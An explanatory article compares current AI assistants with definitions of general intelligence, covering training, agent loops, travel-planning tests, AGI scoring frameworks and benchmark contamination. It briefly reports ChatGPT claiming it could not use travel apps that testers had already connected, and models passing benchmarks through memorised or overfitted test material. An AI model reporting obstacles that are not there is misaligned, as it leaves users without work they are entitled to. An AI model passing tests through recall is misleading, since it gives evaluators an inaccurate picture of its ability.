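# How artificial general intelligence would differ from current chatbots: learning across domains, planning over many steps and solving unseen problems

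## What current assistants are and which three capacities are in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could learn and do any mental task a capable person can. Definitions differ, and the people who build these systems disagree about whether AGI already exists. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying "I think we've achieved AGI", and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, as calling AGI "not a super useful term".

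The best-known AI systems are assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built around a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, to which the company adds tools, memory and safeguards. How far these assistants fall short of AGI depends largely on three capacities: learning that carries over from one domain to another, planning over many steps, and solving problems unlike any in the training material. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, gave an overlapping list of problems that researchers still have to solve: continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

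The models inside these products change every few weeks. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Sol has since begun to reach paying users in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. OpenAI will retire the older GPT-5.6 on December 23, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Google has four Gemini 4 models. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Argon is the most powerful and is open only to selected organisations, Carbon and Neon are paid, and Hydrogen is free.

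Anthropic released its newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. They show why "model" and "assistant" need separate words. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

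### How training makes an assistant

A language model is, physically, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets them, in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The training program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the weights so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. This lowers −log p(next token | text so far), averaged over the whole collection. To predict what follows "the fast train from Madrid to Barcelona takes about", a model needs a fact about Spanish railways. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that next-word prediction is special because it requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Pretraining gives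 a model breadth but does not make it helpful, since a model fresh from pretraining may well continue a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

Fine-tuning trains the model to treat what a user types as something to carry out. Developers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response. This adds little new knowledge and mostly changes which of its possible continuations the model produces.

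The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model no longer has text to imitate. It attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass tests. The training program scores each attempt, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models learn at this stage to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, because doing so more often leads to a correct result.

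Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce solutions that pretraining had already put within reach. If it does only the latter, the ability to solve unseen problems has to come from somewhere else. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by reproducing the full training sequence on a small scale, with chess in place of language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games to teach them which moves people tend to play. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise.

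The result is hard to read as support for either extreme. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already tended to make. On hard ones, it could also strengthen correct moves that the model had almost never made, though it strengthened some wrong ones too. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt rose substantially, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts hardly changed. This is what one would expect if most of the gain came from picking more reliably among solutions the model could already find. The experiment used small models in a closed game, and the check that Shen and colleagues ran in mathematics covered how performance grows with training, not the move-by-move finding.

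In another controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning reliably carried a skill into a new kind of context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. Adding mid-training, or further pretraining on a smaller, better-chosen dataset, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems outside the training range.

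### Weights, context and the agent loop

Once training ends, the company freezes the weights and serves the same set to everyone. In most deployed assistants, what users type does not change the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, so the model was not trained on reports of a hotel opening in August.

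Information about such a hotel can reach the model through its context, the text and images it can access while producing an answer. Contexts have grown enormously. GPT-6.2 Sol takes more than a million tokens, which Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) describes as enough to hold a customer's account history and long operating manuals in one session. But a context lasts only as long as the session. Memory features save notes or past conversations and put the relevant parts into a later context, without changing the model's weights. This kind of memory is a setting in the product. For example, Google recently added a temporary chat option to its search assistant, which according to Punto Informatico neither saves a conversation nor draws on earlier ones.

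The software that does this work is called the harness. It controls the model's input, which actions the model can take and what information is kept between steps. A model on its own only produces text, so the harness also runs the tools. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a search, a click or code to run, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context.

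Repeating that exchange turns a model that answers into an agent that acts. The harness gives the model the goal and everything that has happened so far, the model's output names a next step, and the harness executes it and appends the result. The cycle repeats until the output marks the task as finished or a step needs a person's approval. The loop doesn't require a new kind of model, but the model must choose sensibly at every turn, and it can choose badly even when the right tool is available. In tests of travel apps inside assistants, reported in Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first responded that it could not use Booking.com, Expedia and Viator, although the testers had already connected all three, while Claude used its connected apps with little friction.

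### The same request in 2023 and in 2026

Suppose someone types: plan and book nine days in Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona for two people, for no more than $3,000.

ChatGPT, as most people used it at the start of 2023, would have written a pleasant day-by-day itinerary in a single pass. It had no web access, so it produced hotels and prices from its weights and could not check them. The total might or might not have added up, and it could not book anything. Giving models of that period tools did not help much. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early agent using GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, had access to six travel databases but produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of the requests in a test called TravelPlanner. The test is strict, because a plan passes only if it meets 13 constraints at once, including the budget (*HiMAP-Travel*, 2026). The software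 around the model also matters. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a 91.1% pass rate on the test's validation tasks for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, inside software that retrieves information, plans, and repairs the plan in separate stages.

Given the same request, a late-2026 agent searches live fares and adds them up. If visiting Barcelona at the weekend would exceed the budget, it reverses the order of the cities and recalculates the total. Then it opens the booking sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe how ChatGPT Work, the company's product for longer tasks, can operate some websites that require a login. The user signs in on a screen the model cannot see, and the agent continues from there.

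Trials of actual booking have been simpler than a three-city tour. AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes a test in which Google's Gemini agent was asked for one nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. The agent clicked through menus for 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, then stopped for the passenger's details and again for permission to buy. Google's conversational search, which takes no actions, found a fare $138 lower in under ten seconds. Meta's agent, Muse, found the same lower fare in three minutes and offered to book it. This was one journalist's test on one route, so the timings mean little, but it shows that an agent can be more independent than a chatbot and still do the job worse.

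Companies deliberately make agents stop for the customer's approval. An agent that stops at the payment page is following a rule, so the stop isn't evidence of what the model could have done. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, based on the companies' own announcement, describes a live booking in which an agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight, but the customer had to approve the fare before any money moved. AFAR cites a survey in which 2% of leisure travellers would let an agent book a ticket on its own, and United Airlines has begun to block agents from booking altogether.

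### The three capacities

Learning across domains means getting better at one thing through training or experience in another, and keeping the improvement. A carpenter who takes up sewing already knows to allow for the material that seams use up, and can still build a cupboard a year later. An assistant can discuss both carpentry and sewing because its pretraining text covered both, but this breadth doesn't show whether learning about either one helped it with the other.

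Multi-step planning is the ability to choose and order actions towards a distant goal when later steps depend on earlier ones, and to revise the order when something fails. People do this when they move house. If the lease ends on the 30th, the new keys come on the 2nd and the van firm cancels, they have to rearrange the move around two nights at a friend's flat.

Solving an unseen problem means working out a method that neither training nor past experience supplies. For example, someone stuck in a bathroom after the inside door handle comes off might study the mechanism and open the latch with the end of a toothbrush, without ever having been taught to do so.

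All three capacities can operate with or without close instruction. An assistant told to "book the 9:40 train" only has to carry out the task, while one told to "sort out our holiday" must first work out what the task is, including who is travelling, what they would hate and whether the money is enough. Qi and colleagues built a test that separates these two demands fairly well. Its 800 trip requests draw on an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels and attractions. Many involve a type of traveller, such as one with children or a disability, who needs facilities that the request never spells out. Of the 800 requests, 267 are impossible to satisfy, and the right response to these is to refuse and give the correct reason.

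GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 models in the test, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the requests that had a solution, while the median model did so for 6.6%. Nearly all of GPT-5.6's failures came from missing travellers' unstated needs. It met these needs in 46.3% of the cases where they applied, compared with at least 86.7% for every other kind of requirement. These results may understate what current assistants can do, because OpenAI has since released stronger models. The test also accepts only an itinerary or a refusal, so the models could not ask about unstated needs as a human travel agent would.

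### What a correct answer leaves open

If the agent's plan for Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona is right in every detail, the agent could have produced it in three ways. It might have nearly copied an itinerary that appeared many times in the pretraining text. It might have combined familiar parts, joining a standard Lisbon weekend to a standard Barcelona one with a common rule about cheap midweek hotels. Or it might have found that no familiar pattern fitted the budget, then tried alternatives and traced why each one failed. The plan could be identical, word for word, in all three cases, but they lead to very different expectations about how the agent would handle a request for somewhere few people have written about, under conditions no guidebook considers.

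Teachers face the same puzzle with a pupil's correct answer, but they know roughly what the pupil has read. Pretraining collections are too large for anyone to know them that well, and most tests record only whether the final answer was right. Shen and colleagues give this as a reason for using chess, where an engine can judge every move and where they could make sure that no test position appeared in the training data. This rules out recall of a whole position, but the model may still be combining familiar patterns, because a new position can call for a fork or a pin that appeared many times in the training data on other squares.

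## What the definitions of general intelligence require

Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether it matters that an assistant copied its plan for Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona rather than working it out. A copied plan counts as much as a reasoned one under definitions based only on results, but for almost nothing under those based on how quickly a system gets good at something new. We can compare the definitions by asking whether a system could meet each one simply because its training covered so much, and whether an ordinary person would meet it.

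### Definitions that measure learning

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any machine, however unlike a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, for them, is anything that acts: a person, a dog, a program. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

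Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Here π is the agent, defined as its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. V_μ^π is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could run, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

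The formula has no term for learning, but agents that learn faster score higher. For example, an environment might give a reward whenever the agent repeats the last symbol it saw. An agent that discovers this after three tries collects nearly all the available reward, while one that needs three hundred can't recover the rewards it missed.

The formula also doesn't mention instructions. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that an agent understands language, so they borrowed a method from animal experiments, where researchers guide a rat with food because they can't explain the goal to it. An assistant's ability to carry out requests therefore doesn't directly raise its score. They admit a drawback, which is that an agent with a low score may have failed to solve the task or may never have worked out what it was. They also distinguish static tests, which pose one-off problems, from dynamic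 tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each attempt and uses the next problem to see whether it helped. Most exams that developers give their assistants are static.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a person or for ChatGPT. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never confirm that it has reached it. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the facts is the best, to justify giving simple ones more weight. The objection has some force, because the problems people care about, such as planning a family holiday, aren't generally the ones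 with short programs.

Legg and Hutter also considered whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They decided that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience more than intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, built his whole definition on a similar idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, and treats skill itself as only the product of intelligence.

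The efficiency depends on three quantities. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the practice or data it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task lies from anything the experience covered. In outline, Chollet's formal version divides generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience and averages the result over a range of tasks. Suppose two people who had never seen a chessboard reach the same standard, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent at chess. A program that stored the right move for every position would have perfect skill but, in this sense, hardly any intelligence.

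An assistant's experience includes all its pretraining data. If a model trained on more travel writing than anyone could read in a lifetime produces a good itinerary, that is weak evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition, since enough experience can produce skill at almost anything. But people outside a company rarely know how much relevant material a model was trained on, so they can't measure its skill relative to its experience. Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to get around this problem, using puzzles that should be new to everyone.

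That solution has its own weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, suggests more broadly that efficient learning is surely one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably includes more. That seems right, since an elderly judge who now learns slowly can still have good judgement.

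### Definitions that measure performance

By contrast, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, in their "Levels of AGI" (2023), as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. An assistant that copied the three-city plan would get the same credit as one that worked it out by reasoning.

The framework rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo is a Virtuoso, but a narrow one because it only plays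 the board game Go. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach the 50th percentile across most tasks. Systems from around 2024 did not, so they were rated one level lower, as "Emerging AGI". A 2025 update of the framework left that rating unchanged, according to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*

On this view, current assistants performed too unevenly across tasks. Excellent results in coding don't raise a system to the Competent level if it falls short of the median on too many other tasks. But the framework's measure of breadth is crude. It classes a system as either narrow or general, so an assistant could double the number of tasks it does well and keep the same label. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System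 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks in several domains.

OpenAI's definition, which Todd quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" means that a system must also work independently of instruction. Software that drafted every contract in a law firm would fall short, however good its drafts, if a lawyer decided what to draft and checked each page. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would have to prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. He wrote in early 2026, when GPT-5.4 was current, and thought it clear that no system came close.

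Some people reply that the underlying models are already clever enough and lack only the right software around them. Todd answers that several of the gaps look like gaps in ability, and that nobody has AGI until someone builds that software. The second point is hard to dispute, because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of systems, not models.

"Economically valuable" is a less stable criterion, because it ties intelligence to what people will pay for. If a machine makes translation almost free, translation no longer counts as valuable work, and the work that still counts is increasingly what the machine can't do. The most extreme economic definition leaves out tasks altogether. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being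 generally intelligent.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human mental abilities into broad groups according to which test results tend to rise and fall together. They chose ten abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

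| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the planted typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from simple sums to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
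| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

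Each ability breaks down into smaller ones with their own pass marks. In science, a model earns one point for a top grade in the American Advanced Placement exams in one subject and two points, the maximum, for top grades in two. To test induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a series of shapes has a piece missing. Each set exists in pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets no points for scoring below the human median, one for beating it and two for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 scored two of the four points.

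Other parts rely on public tests. Hendrycks and colleagues treat passing most of these as necessary but not sufficient, and advise graders to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. Grading takes some judgement, and they accept that different people may reach different totals.

Planning is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 earned it. The sample problem asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, where a travel day counts towards both cities. London has direct flights to the other two cities, but there are none between those two. The traveller also wants to meet a friend in Bucharest towards the end, so the only possible order is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. The problem states every condition and nothing goes wrong along the way, so earning the point is weak evidence that a model could carry out a whole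 project.

Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, and both models scored zero on every part of it. The tester presents something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a set of faces with names, or an invented cipher, and later asks about it in a new session with search and other external tools switched off. Many of the tasks specify a gap of "48 hours' worth of experiences". Some check whether the model applies what it was told without a reminder, for example by still using the punctuation style a user asked for a week earlier. A model with frozen weights can recall only what the product has saved from earlier sessions.

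A reader commenting on Todd's essay objects that human ability also depends on tools, since a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper, and more still with mathematical software. By that reasoning, an assistant with good notes remembers as legitimately as a person with a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts and searches of stored documents as workarounds that hide the weakness in memory. Long contexts require a lot of computation, and in their view they fail once a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. The diary comparison doesn't fully answer their point, because a person who keeps a diary also remembers a good deal that was never written in it. But if a system with saved notes did as well on the tests as a person's memory, it would be odd to keep scoring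 it zero. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better on memory in particular.

The published profile is now dated. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2. The 57% score is for a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how far current assistants are from general intelligence.

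Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by a team that includes Morris and Legg. The paper builds on the earlier levels but starts from ten mental faculties, which the business site Enterprise DNA lists as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem-solving and social cognition. It criticizes existing efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. The second criticism applies to several parts of the Hendrycks framework, where the pass mark is a fixed score instead of the result of a group of adults who took the same tests. DeepMind's framework was also unfinished when it appeared. Burnell and Kelly's March 17 announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), launched a public competition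 to build the tests it needs.

### How an average can hide a zero

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They sum to 57, an average of 5.7 out of 10. An average lets high scores offset low ones, so a model's skill at geometry can make up for its inability to remember what happened the day before.

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which puts its geometric mean at 0, even though its ordinary average of 5.7 would place it more than halfway to AGI. If its memory storage score rose to 1 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise only to 5.8, while the geometric mean would rise to about 4.9.

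Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for the stricter way of combining them. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting storage, and in engineering the weakest component often limits the whole machine. On this view, general intelligence means being good enough at everything essential. But a plain geometric mean is too harsh to be useful, because a single zero wipes out all other progress. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages, with s for each score and n for the number of scores:

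AGI_p = ((1/n) · Σ s^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0 and equals the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati averages the results over every p between −1 and 1, and GPT-5's score drops to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total. Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, the method also replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. The size of the replacement is a free choice. With ten scores, a replacement a thousand times larger would double the 16%, even though the model's memory would be no better. In support of the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles,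 where it scored between about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated tests are not in the same units and their closeness may be chance.

A more serious difficulty is that a deaf adult could score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero. Legg and Hutter recall that the psychologist David Wechsler added non-verbal problems to intelligence tests partly because verbal ones put deaf people at a disadvantage. Whoever designs a measure that penalizes gaps has to decide which gaps are disabling, because the calculation can't determine that.

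*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) examines how to weight the ten abilities. Equal weighting is itself a strong claim that all ten matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, however fast and knowledgeable it is. Reynolds proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, adjusted for which abilities the others depend on. An illustrative set gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory 12%, reading and writing together 12%, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

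With these weights, GPT-5 scores about 64% in total. The correction raises its score because memory storage, which the model lacks, now counts for 7% instead of 10%. Reynolds offers the weights only as a starting point, but the result exposes a problem with borrowing them from human data. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so differences among test-takers are weak evidence of how much it matters to lack the ability altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because patterns that hold among people may not hold among AI systems. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to weaken one ability at a time in an AI system and see what else fails, as Reynolds suggests.

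Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a fresh session, the 70% measured something temporary. One proposed remedy is to teach the system something, wait, and test it again with no outside support, then report the result separately from the average.

### Who would pass

In principle, broad training could earn a program a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure. No training could cover every environment, but the weights shrink so fast as environments get more complex that a finite list of simple ones accounts for nearly all of the total weight. A program prepared for that list would still have to work out from its first few moves which environment it was in, but it could score well without handling any others.

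Chollet's definition rules out success by breadth alone, since more training increases the denominator. The Levels framework mostly allows it. Its tasks do include learning new skills, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially. OpenAI's definition allows success by breadth alone wherever future work resembles past work, which is true of much paid work. In the Hendrycks framework, even perfect training could take a model only to 90%, because the memory tests use material first presented after training ends.

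An ordinary person would not meet most of these definitions. A nurse of average ability isn't also an average bookkeeper, translator and contract lawyer, so hardly anyone would reach the Competent level across most skilled tasks. Nobody outperforms other people at most of the work in the economy. Todd defends such standards by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. That is a sensible reason when asking who will do the work, but it is less relevant to whether a system can think like a person.

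Full marks in the Hendrycks framework require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus, although the framework sounds closer to ordinary life. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not simply someone with a degree. One task in the memory section requires at least 90% accuracy on a list of 10 to 20 words after two days. Most people would lose points in that section, but they wouldn't score zero, because they could still say what happened in a film they saw at the weekend. Only Chollet's definition takes an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle as its standard, so ordinary people meet it more or less by design.

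So an assistant can fail to meet a definition of AGI without lacking something everyone has. GPT-5's zeros are better evidence of such a gap than its total score. It scored zero on memory storage and on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is worth one point out of a hundred. In this test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule while the tester says only "right" or "wrong". Once the person has found the rule, the tester changes it without warning. In nearly all the other reasoning tasks, the tester explains what to do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that definitions based on human ability tests leave open whether general intelligence requires more than success on such prompted tasks.

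## How a test can separate following instructions from solving a problem independently

A system can do well on many tests by following the explanation that comes with them. To find out how much the explanation helps, a tester can set the same task several times, removing part of the explanation each time.

### One task at four levels of help

Suppose sales at a small shoe shop have fallen by a fifth since spring because the card reader keeps failing on busy Saturdays and customers without cash leave. An agent can read the shop's records and messages, change prices and order equipment.

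| Help given | Instructions to the agent | Ability this version adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | Total each product's sales by month, take the three biggest falls, and match the rival shop's prices on those products | Understanding steps and carrying them out accurately |
| Method named | Break the fall down by product, day and payment type, find where it is concentrated, and fix the cause | Turning a method into steps |
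| Goal only | Sales have fallen. Find out why and do something about it | Choosing a method, and dropping it if it doesn't fit |
| No goal | Here are the shop's records and accounts. Help run the place | Noticing a problem and judging that it matters |

An agent given the full procedure can follow every step correctly and still leave the shop worse off, because whoever wrote the steps assumed that prices were causing the losses. A good employee might point out that all the losses fall on Saturdays, but a test that scores only the steps gives no credit for this.

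When the tester names only the method, the agent has to decide which records to use and how to handle a week with missing data. It still gets a large hint, because the tester has already thought of looking at payment types. When the tester gives only the goal, the agent must come up with possible causes, work out what evidence would tell them apart, and decide when it knows enough to act.

If nobody mentions sales, the agent must notice that they have fallen and judge that this matters more than a late delivery or an unanswered email. This version is the hardest to grade, because no answer key can list everything a sensible manager might do. Failure is also ambiguous, because companies train assistants to do what users ask. An agent that never mentions sales may have missed the fall, or noticed it and treated it as outside its job.

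The drop in score from one level to the next is more informative than any single score. For example, two agents might both succeed 40% of the time when given only the goal. If the first succeeds 90% of the time with the full procedure, its main weakness is choosing what to do. If the procedure raises the second agent's success rate only to 45%, that agent is poor at carrying out the work.

Surge AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, has a test close to the goal-only level. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the test's healthcare version examines whether agents "can figure out what needs to be done" without exact directions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 48.3%. Without scores for the same tasks with the procedure supplied, it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from deciding what to do and how much from doing it.

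Comparing levels of instruction is easier with AI assistants than with people. Someone who has followed the full procedure will remember it when later given only the goal, so researchers need a separate group of people for each level. A model with frozen weights can start fresh each time, as long as the tester turns off the product's memory.

However, the training data may contain help that the prompt leaves out. Advice on falling sales is common, so an agent given only the goal may reproduce a standard checklist it learned in training. A test of independence therefore has to control what the system has already seen as well as what the tester tells it.

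### What instruction-following benchmarks score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Instruction-following benchmarks are close to the full-procedure level, since they measure whether a model does exactly what the user specified. The best known, IFEval, dates from 2023 and has about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction, according to LLM Stats' *IFEval*. A typical prompt might be to summarize a report in at least 300 words and use the word "budget" twice. A program counts the words and looks for "budget", but it doesn't check whether the summary is accurate.

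The best models score close to the maximum on this test. LLM Stats lists a top score of 95%, and LLM Reference's *IFEval* lists one of 96.8% from October 2026. Both sites collect results from elsewhere, so the difference between the two scores means little.

Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, built a harder successor to IFEval called IFBench, which adds 58 new constraints to requests from real user conversations. According to LabIndex, a site that summarises benchmarks, the main finding was that models had strongly overfitted to IFEval. They had learned its 25 types of instruction but failed on unfamiliar ones. Part of their apparent skill at following instructions therefore came from familiarity with the test.

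One IFBench constraint forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. If a user asks how to treat a wine stain, "Press the towel down" fails because "the" and "towel" both start with t, while "Paint over the stain" passes. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, a model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every constraint in it, but the quality of the advice doesn't count.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The ranking looks quite different from rankings of general ability. In May, Ai2 reported that three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind the leader on a broad index of model ability. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash also scored slightly higher on IFBench than its larger Gemini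 3.1 Pro. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, told Ai2 that training models in coding and tool use rarely makes them better at following complex instructions.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could find the faulty card reader. Following instructions still matters, because an agent that ignores the owner's spending limit has solved a different problem from the one it was given. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index in June 2026, in the same update that gave more weight to tasks for agents, though it still runs the test separately.

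### When the model has already seen the problem

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or close copies of them. The same task can then test memory instead of problem-solving.

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark whose tasks come from real problem reports in 12 public software projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The tasks appear to give the model a goal without a method for reaching it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review the tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

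OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, most often tests so strict that they rejected working solutions. The tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

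That percentage applies only to the audited tasks. About 82 of them were faulty, or 16% of the full benchmark. If all the other tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement to show.

The faulty tasks also helped to reveal contamination, because a model that passes a test for an unstated detail either guessed the detail or already knew it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

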